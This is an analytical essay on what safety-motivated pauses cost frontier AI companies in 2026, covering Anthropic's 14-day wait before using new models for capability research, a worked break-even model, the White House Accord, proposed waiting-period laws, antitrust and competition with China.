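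Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic can still test the model, use it for safety research or sell it during the wait.

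The wait should take less than 14 days from Anthropic's progress, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model makes research k times as fast, the time lost is

14 × (1 − 1/k) days.

A model that doubles the speed of research would delay Anthropic by seven days, and one that raises it by 20% would delay it by a little over two. Häggström (2026) thinks, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, that the wait is far too short to make anyone safe. The waits would add up to only 12 weeks even over the six further generations of Claude that he imagines. Delays this short are poor evidence that a laboratory can slow down substantially without losing its market position.

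### What the companies say it costs

Both companies have said that slowing down puts them at a disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese rival.

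The companies making these statements have a reason to stress how much delays hurt them. A company that wants credit for a sacrifice, or wants the government to slow its rivals too, gains by making the sacrifice sound large. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI was openly calling for a slower race by September 9. Two days later, Siddiqui reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked with staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories.

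None of the halts in 2026 is known to have stopped a company's training for more than a few months. A report summarised by Fudan University repeats the common warning that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind, which may well be true of a long pause.

### Where the companies stood

OpenAI began 2026 ahead of Anthropic in revenue and valuation.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
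| Revenue at the end of 2025, as a yearly rate | About $9 billion | More than $20 billion |
| Valuation when raising money in February (Anthropic) and March (OpenAI) | $380 billion | $852 billion |
| Share of Ramp's business customers paying for its models, April | 34% | 32% |

Anthropic's revenue had passed a yearly rate of $30 billion by early April, before the company announced Mythos Preview. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue grew more slowly than Anthropic's in the second quarter and that OpenAI's losses deepened. OpenAI first paused training after that quarter ended, so its pauses cannot have caused Anthropic to start catching up.

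The pauses might have made things worse afterwards. In early December, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) described a growth problem at the company. But the trend had begun before the pauses, and a freeze on new subscriptions would also have reduced growth. ChatGPT still has a large consumer audience. In the September interview, Thompson and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed whether having a billion users might be a disadvantage.

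Scores on standard tests of AI ability do not show that either company fell behind technically. In September, GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had slowed in August, scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the FrontierMath mathematics test, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the FrontierCode 2.0 programming test, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison. Both models had probably finished most of their training before the longest pauses, so any damage would appear in later models.

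#### Anthropic's share sale

Between February and November 2026, Anthropic withheld a model for four months and stopped some training for several weeks. Its valuation more than quadrupled over the same period. The company first sold shares to the public on November 19, raising about $81 billion at $83 a share. The price rose 17% that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

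Investors did not think those delays had ruined the company. However, the price on November 19 may not have reflected the pretraining delay, because Amodei announced it 11 days later. The shares fell below $83 within a week of the sale, before his announcement, but by December 4 they stood about 45% above that price. Such a rise would be surprising if investors had seen the delay as a serious loss of position. It could still have hidden a smaller loss, since even a 4% fall in a company worth $1.75 trillion, or $70 billion, would go unnoticed among swings this large.

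### Whether a name for safety pays

Amodei argues that a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition for staff and customers then pushes others to adopt it. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

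If this works, rivals pay for the same precautions, so the first company to adopt them falls less far behind. But its hiring advantage also fades, because it is no longer the only company taking them. The goodwill gain may therefore be largest at the beginning, and would be hard to find in figures collected after every rival had copied the precautions.

Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence on others but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that it could encourage better safety from second place. Amodei agrees that Anthropic need not be first to do this, but thinks its influence would be weaker. His argument does not always favour caution, because a company that accepts it can also justify haste as a way of protecting its influence over safety.

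The clearest case of a rival taking business from a more careful company came in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a "supply chain risk", and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

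Anthropic also won customers because of the dispute. On February 28 Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, found that the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT nearly quadrupled from the day before. The military contract was worth up to $200 million, which was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, then running at $14 billion a year. But the label threatened further business with government suppliers, and one weekend's surge in downloads may not last. People were also responding to a public fight with the government, which attracts much more attention than a six-week delay to pretraining.

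That same week, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause. Its revenue still more than doubled by early April, which suggests that few customers cared about the promise or that few had heard it was gone. The dispute with the military may also have improved Anthropic's reputation for safety just when the policy change could have damaged it.

Anthropic still showed restraint after the rewrite, withholding Mythos and delaying pretraining. But it can now end a delay more easily if a rival gets close, so investors and staff risk less when it slows down. Rivals also have less reason to believe that a pause will last, and in some models the spread of restraint depends on that belief.

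### Why the data cannot isolate the effect

Very little time has passed. Anthropic was not due to begin pretraining its next model until January 2027 at the earliest, and customers will not see that model until after RL and testing. Sales and benchmark scores in December 2026 therefore provide almost no evidence about the effects of the six-week delay. The effects of OpenAI's August pause could have started to appear, but the company's largest planned run would have taken time to produce a model even if it had started on schedule.

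The market is also growing too fast for small losses to stand out. Between the end of 2025 and early April, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% a month. At that rate, a delay that cost the company 4% of its revenue would set it back only about three days. Growth has probably slowed since then, but it would have to slow a great deal for a loss of that size to be noticeable.

A shortage of computing power can lead companies to limit access to a model, put off training runs and turn customers away, all of which could look like the result of safety work. Caution also changes how much computing power is left for customers, because monitoring uses some of it and a pause in training can free some up. A company that cannot meet demand for its current model loses fewer sales by delaying the next one, so the delays of 2026 may have reduced sales less than delays usually would.

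Several laboratories also slowed at once, which makes the effect of any one pause harder to measure. If OpenAI and Anthropic each lost three weeks in August, the gap between them would have stayed the same, as it would under a rule that applied to both. Their market shares would then show no effect, and a reader could wrongly conclude that either company could have stopped alone without losing market share. A comparison with a laboratory that kept going would be better, but such a laboratory is hard to identify. Axios reported in August that every major laboratory had recently had a cyber incident, and Anthropic's summer pause shows that a company can stop for weeks without outsiders knowing.

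Anthropic's six-week delay could eventually provide better evidence, because no accident forced it and Amodei said in advance which month it would start. Much will depend on what rivals release in the weeks when Anthropic's model would otherwise have been on sale.

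## Estimating the cost of a pause for a leading AI company

A company deciding whether to pause can estimate the loss, although sales figures cannot yet show how the pauses of 2026 affected AI companies. An imaginary laboratory is about to release its next model two weeks before a rival releases an equally good one. It pauses for six weeks to do safety work, so its model comes out four weeks after the rival's. Every figure in the table is an assumption.

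| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Lead over the nearest rival | Two weeks |
| Length of the pause | Six weeks |
| Monthly revenue | $5 billion |
| Share of revenue that moves to rivals while the laboratory is behind | 5% |
| Part of that share that stays away for another year | Half |
| Cost of a serious incident to the laboratory | $50 billion |

The rival has the better model for about a month, and the laboratory loses

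while it is behind: 5% × $5 billion × 1 month = $0.25 billion

over the next year: 2.5% × $5 billion × 12 months = $1.5 billion

which makes $1.75 billion in all. That is 3.5% of the cost of an incident, so the pause pays once it cuts the chance of one by 3.5 percentage points, for example from 10% to 6.5%. If the chance was only 2% to begin with, even perfect safety work would not repay the laboratory.

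The $5 billion is a guess at a leading company's monthly revenue in late 2026. Anthropic's revenue in early April was running at $30 billion a year, or $2.5 billion a month, and using that figure would halve both the loss and the break-even. Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because the company no longer pays for the computing that the departed customers used.

The $50 billion figure for the cost of a serious incident is even less certain. It is about 3% of what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading, and more than twice what the 737 MAX crashes had cost Boeing by January 2020. None of the incidents behind the pauses of 2026 is known to have cost a laboratory close to $50 billion. If a serious incident cost only $5 billion, the pause would have to reduce the chance of one by 35 percentage points to pay for itself, which is hardly possible.

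The next table changes one assumption at a time. When the lead changes, the share of revenue that moves also changes, in proportion to how long the laboratory is behind.

| Change | Share that moves | How long half of it stays away | Loss | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 12 months | $1.75 billion | 3.5 points |
| Lead of six weeks | None | – | None | None |
| Lead of four weeks | 2.5% | 12 months | $0.8 billion | 1.6 points |
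| No lead | 7.5% | 12 months | $2.8 billion | 5.6 points |
| Few customers move | 1% | 12 months | $0.35 billion | 0.7 points |
| Many customers move | 20% | 12 months | $7 billion | 14 points |
| Customers soon return | 5% | 3 months | $0.6 billion | 1.3 points |
| Customers stay away | 5% | 3 years | $4.75 billion | 9.5 points |

The break-even depends mostly on how much revenue customers move and how long they keep it away. If 1% of revenue moves and half of it stays away for three months, the break-even is a quarter of a percentage point. If 20% moves and half of it stays away for three years, the break-even is 38 percentage points. An AI company can narrow this range better than outsiders because it knows how much its customers spent before, during and after the last time a rival had a better model.

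The stock market is little help in checking the estimate. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on November 30, the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). A loss of $1.75 billion would be 0.1% of the company's value, too little to detect in a movement of that size.

It is also hard to estimate how much risk a pause removes. Constantin reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That count alone is not enough to tell whether the chance of a serious incident fell by five percentage points or by 0.05.

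### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate counts only what an incident would cost the laboratory. If an incident also did $200 billion of harm to outsiders, the pause would be worthwhile for society if it cut the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points. The true threshold is probably lower, because most of the $1.75 billion goes to rivals and is not lost to society.

If computers costing $500 million a month sat idle for six weeks, the pause would cost about $0.7 billion more and the break-even would rise to 4.9 points. A laboratory could avoid much of this cost by using the computers for safety research or to serve customers.

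AI-assisted research makes each week of delay matter more. The nonprofit METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. At that rate, a laboratory four weeks behind lacks almost eight weeks of progress at the old pace. Customers would see a wider gap between the two models, so more of them might leave. If 10% of revenue moved instead of 5%, the break-even would double to seven points.

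The estimate also assumes that the laboratory falls behind only once. If its next model also arrives four weeks after the rival's, it may lose customers again. But the safety work might prevent a later halt, as better security in August might have for OpenAI.

### What would make caution cheaper

A rule that stopped every laboratory for the same six weeks would remove most of the loss, because the careful laboratory would keep its two-week lead. Its only losses would be those that come with any delay, such as idle computers and delayed income from the new model.

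The rule would not have to cover all the safety work. Suppose it required four weeks from every laboratory and the careful one still took six. The extra two weeks would use up the careful laboratory's lead, but its model would come out at the same time as its rival's. Even a modest legal minimum can therefore let a laboratory keep a higher voluntary standard without falling behind.

Disclosure of unreleased models would help laboratories that do not know how far ahead they are. Suppose a laboratory thinks it equally likely that it has no lead or a six-week lead, and that a pause would cut the chance of a $50 billion incident by 2.5 percentage points, a benefit worth $1.25 billion. It expects to lose about $1.4 billion by pausing, so it carries on. If it could see its rivals' unreleased models, it would pause whenever it had the six-week lead, because it would lose no customers by doing so.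 But disclosure can also discourage caution. If the reduction in risk were worth $1.5 billion, the laboratory would pause without knowing its lead, but would carry on if it learned that it had none.

Outside evaluators could make such disclosures believable. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Evaluators could confirm that a laboratory had paused, which would give its rivals less reason to hurry. They could also shorten the pause by finding problems during training. If they did four of the six weeks of checks before the model was finished, the laboratory would keep its place.

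Liability, by contrast, makes incidents more expensive for the company that causes them. If courts made the laboratory pay a quarter of the $200 billion of harm to outsiders, an incident would cost it $100 billion in total and the break-even would fall to 1.75 points. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety laws should not protect them. Under such a standard, a pause could save money even if it failed to prevent the incident, because it would help show that the company had taken reasonable care.

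Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough on its own, since companies' incentives still would not match society's. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it owns, so a start-up worth $10 billion risks the same amount whether it causes $20 billion of harm or $2 trillion.

The laboratory could recover the cost of a pause by winning customers who demand proof of safety. New customers who added about 3% to its revenue for a year would cover the full $1.75 billion. They would need evidence they could check, such as an auditor's published report. Otherwise, a careless rival could win them by making the same promises.

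### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The document is two pages long, one of them for signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

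- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

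The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the accord leaves open whether its measures should later become law. For now, it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord could help cautious companies a little, because monitoring takes computing power and a company that pays for it loses less ground if its rivals pay too. But Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. One company could satisfy the accord with a week of checks while another spent two months, and the second would still lose ground during the extra weeks. The accord also does not require companies to publish their audit results, so buyers cannot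 use the audits to choose a safer product.

The accord contains no request for anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Proposed speed limits in law

An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before releasing it. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If a laboratory had finished everything else and was the only one to comply, it would lose about a month, the same amount of time that the imaginary laboratory spent behind its rival. The complying laboratory would lose less if it ran its own final tests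 during the 30 days.

Amodei wanted the order to go further. He called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In November he proposed a broader law, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block a release or a training run. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

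Two other parts of the proposed law would directly limit how fast companies can move. The first is a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. The second would bar a company from training or deploying a model beyond set capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

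The table applies the formula for Anthropic's 14-day wait, which allows for researchers' continued use of the previous model, to the longer periods.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Time lost in a 14-day wait | In a 60-day wait | In a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

These figures help explain why Anthropic did not adopt the wait that Amodei recommends for everyone. Even if the new model speeds up research by only 20%, a company that waited 60 to 90 days while its rivals did not would lose 10 to 15 days with each generation, which is most or all of a two-week lead. With a 14-day wait, it would lose about two days.

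The effect on market position would depend on how the law defined a more capable model. If the term meant a model better than any other company's, the leader would have to wait but a rival that later matched it would not, so the leader's advantage would shrink with every generation. If it meant a model better than the company's own previous one, both would have to wait, and the gap would change much less.

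A waiting period would also be easy to break in secret, since outsiders cannot see which model a company's researchers are using. Gan points out that a laboratory can improve its chance of winning by secretly speeding up, even when everyone seems to comply. Enforcing the law would therefore depend on the embedded evaluators.

### Whether common rules protect incumbents

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules to keep challengers out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so they could slow down together. According to the headline, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging".

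This suspicion has a sound economic basis. A slowdown that binds everyone tends to preserve the companies' ranking from the day it starts, and established companies can keep selling their existing products during it. The American drug law of 1962 likewise hurt small companies more than large ones.

Amodei's answer is to apply the law only at or near the frontier. Start-ups that build smaller models, or build products on other companies' models, would be exempt. The rule might even help a challenger below the threshold, which could catch up while the leaders wait. Once it reached the frontier, the challenger would have to meet the same requirements. But Scott Alexander estimates that safety testing would cost $25 million a year, a small fraction of the billions the challenger would already be spending on training.

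Customers might suffer if a slowdown weakened competition, but Gan notes that a limit on research would also free computing power to serve them. That might lower prices, although the model does not include prices and so cannot show whether companies would pass on the savings.

The objection seems stronger against the exemption than against a law. Under a broad exemption, the companies could decide among themselves how far to slow down and for how long, and they would have a reason to choose terms that suited them. Congress can also write a bad law under pressure from large companies, but their rivals and customers would at least have a chance to oppose it.

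### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Competition law generally forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and releasing better products is one of the main ways AI companies compete. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's concern that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust questions. A company that feared a lawsuit might therefore refuse to discuss a joint pause, even if all its rivals wanted one.

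Antitrust law allows some cooperation. Under US Department of Justice guidance, qualifying joint research and standard-setting fall under the "rule of reason", so courts weigh an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

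An agreement to share test methods is much easier to defend than an agreement to delay products. A joint six-week pause falls between a safety standard and a limit on output, and a court might reasonably ask why the companies could not have made their products safe without it. A waiting period required by law avoids most of this difficulty, because companies would not need to agree on anything with their rivals. American companies are also generally allowed to lobby together for such a law.

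A narrow antitrust exemption could be useful if Congress acts too slowly. It could cover safety tests and the timing of training runs, but not prices, customers or wages. It could also expire after a year or two. Gan's model supports treating rules on pace separately from agreements on prices or output, but it does not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

### Whether Chinese developers would catch up

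The argument about China applies mainly to rules that slow all the American companies. If one company pauses for six weeks, another American company is likely to overtake it before a Chinese one does, and the United States keeps most of its lead. If all the American companies pause, only foreign developers can use the time to catch up.

The danger depends on the length of the delay. At the lower end of Amodei's range, American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and a six-week pause would leave them about four and a half months ahead. But a 12-month delay, the longest that Gan allows in one version of a common rule, would use up the whole lead even at the upper end of the range. Amodei thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

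A waiting period would gradually use up the lead. Suppose American companies train two new generations of models a year and wait 60 to 90 days after each, while Chinese developers do not wait but otherwise advance at the same pace. If each generation speeds up research by 20%, the Americans lose 20 to 30 days a year, and a six-month lead lasts six to nine years. If each generation doubles the speed of research, they lose 60 to 90 days a year, and the lead lasts two to three years. The waiting period therefore shrinks the lead fastest when AI is improving itself fastest, which is also when Amodei thinks waiting is most needed.

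Amodei replies that the United States can slow China in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees and supports three bills that Amodei has endorsed alongside the safety law. If tighter export controls on chips worked, they would give American companies more time to spend on safety. But China could respond by making more of its own chips, so it would be risky for Congress to rely on that extra time before the controls have produced it.

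Amodei also wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of a shared limit on the pace of AI development that each side could verify. Until they agree on one, Congress could limit the risk by suspending the waiting periods if Chinese models came within, say, three months of American ones. Congress would need a measure of the gap that companies could not easily manipulate, because any company that wanted to end the waiting periods would have a reason to exaggerate China's progress.
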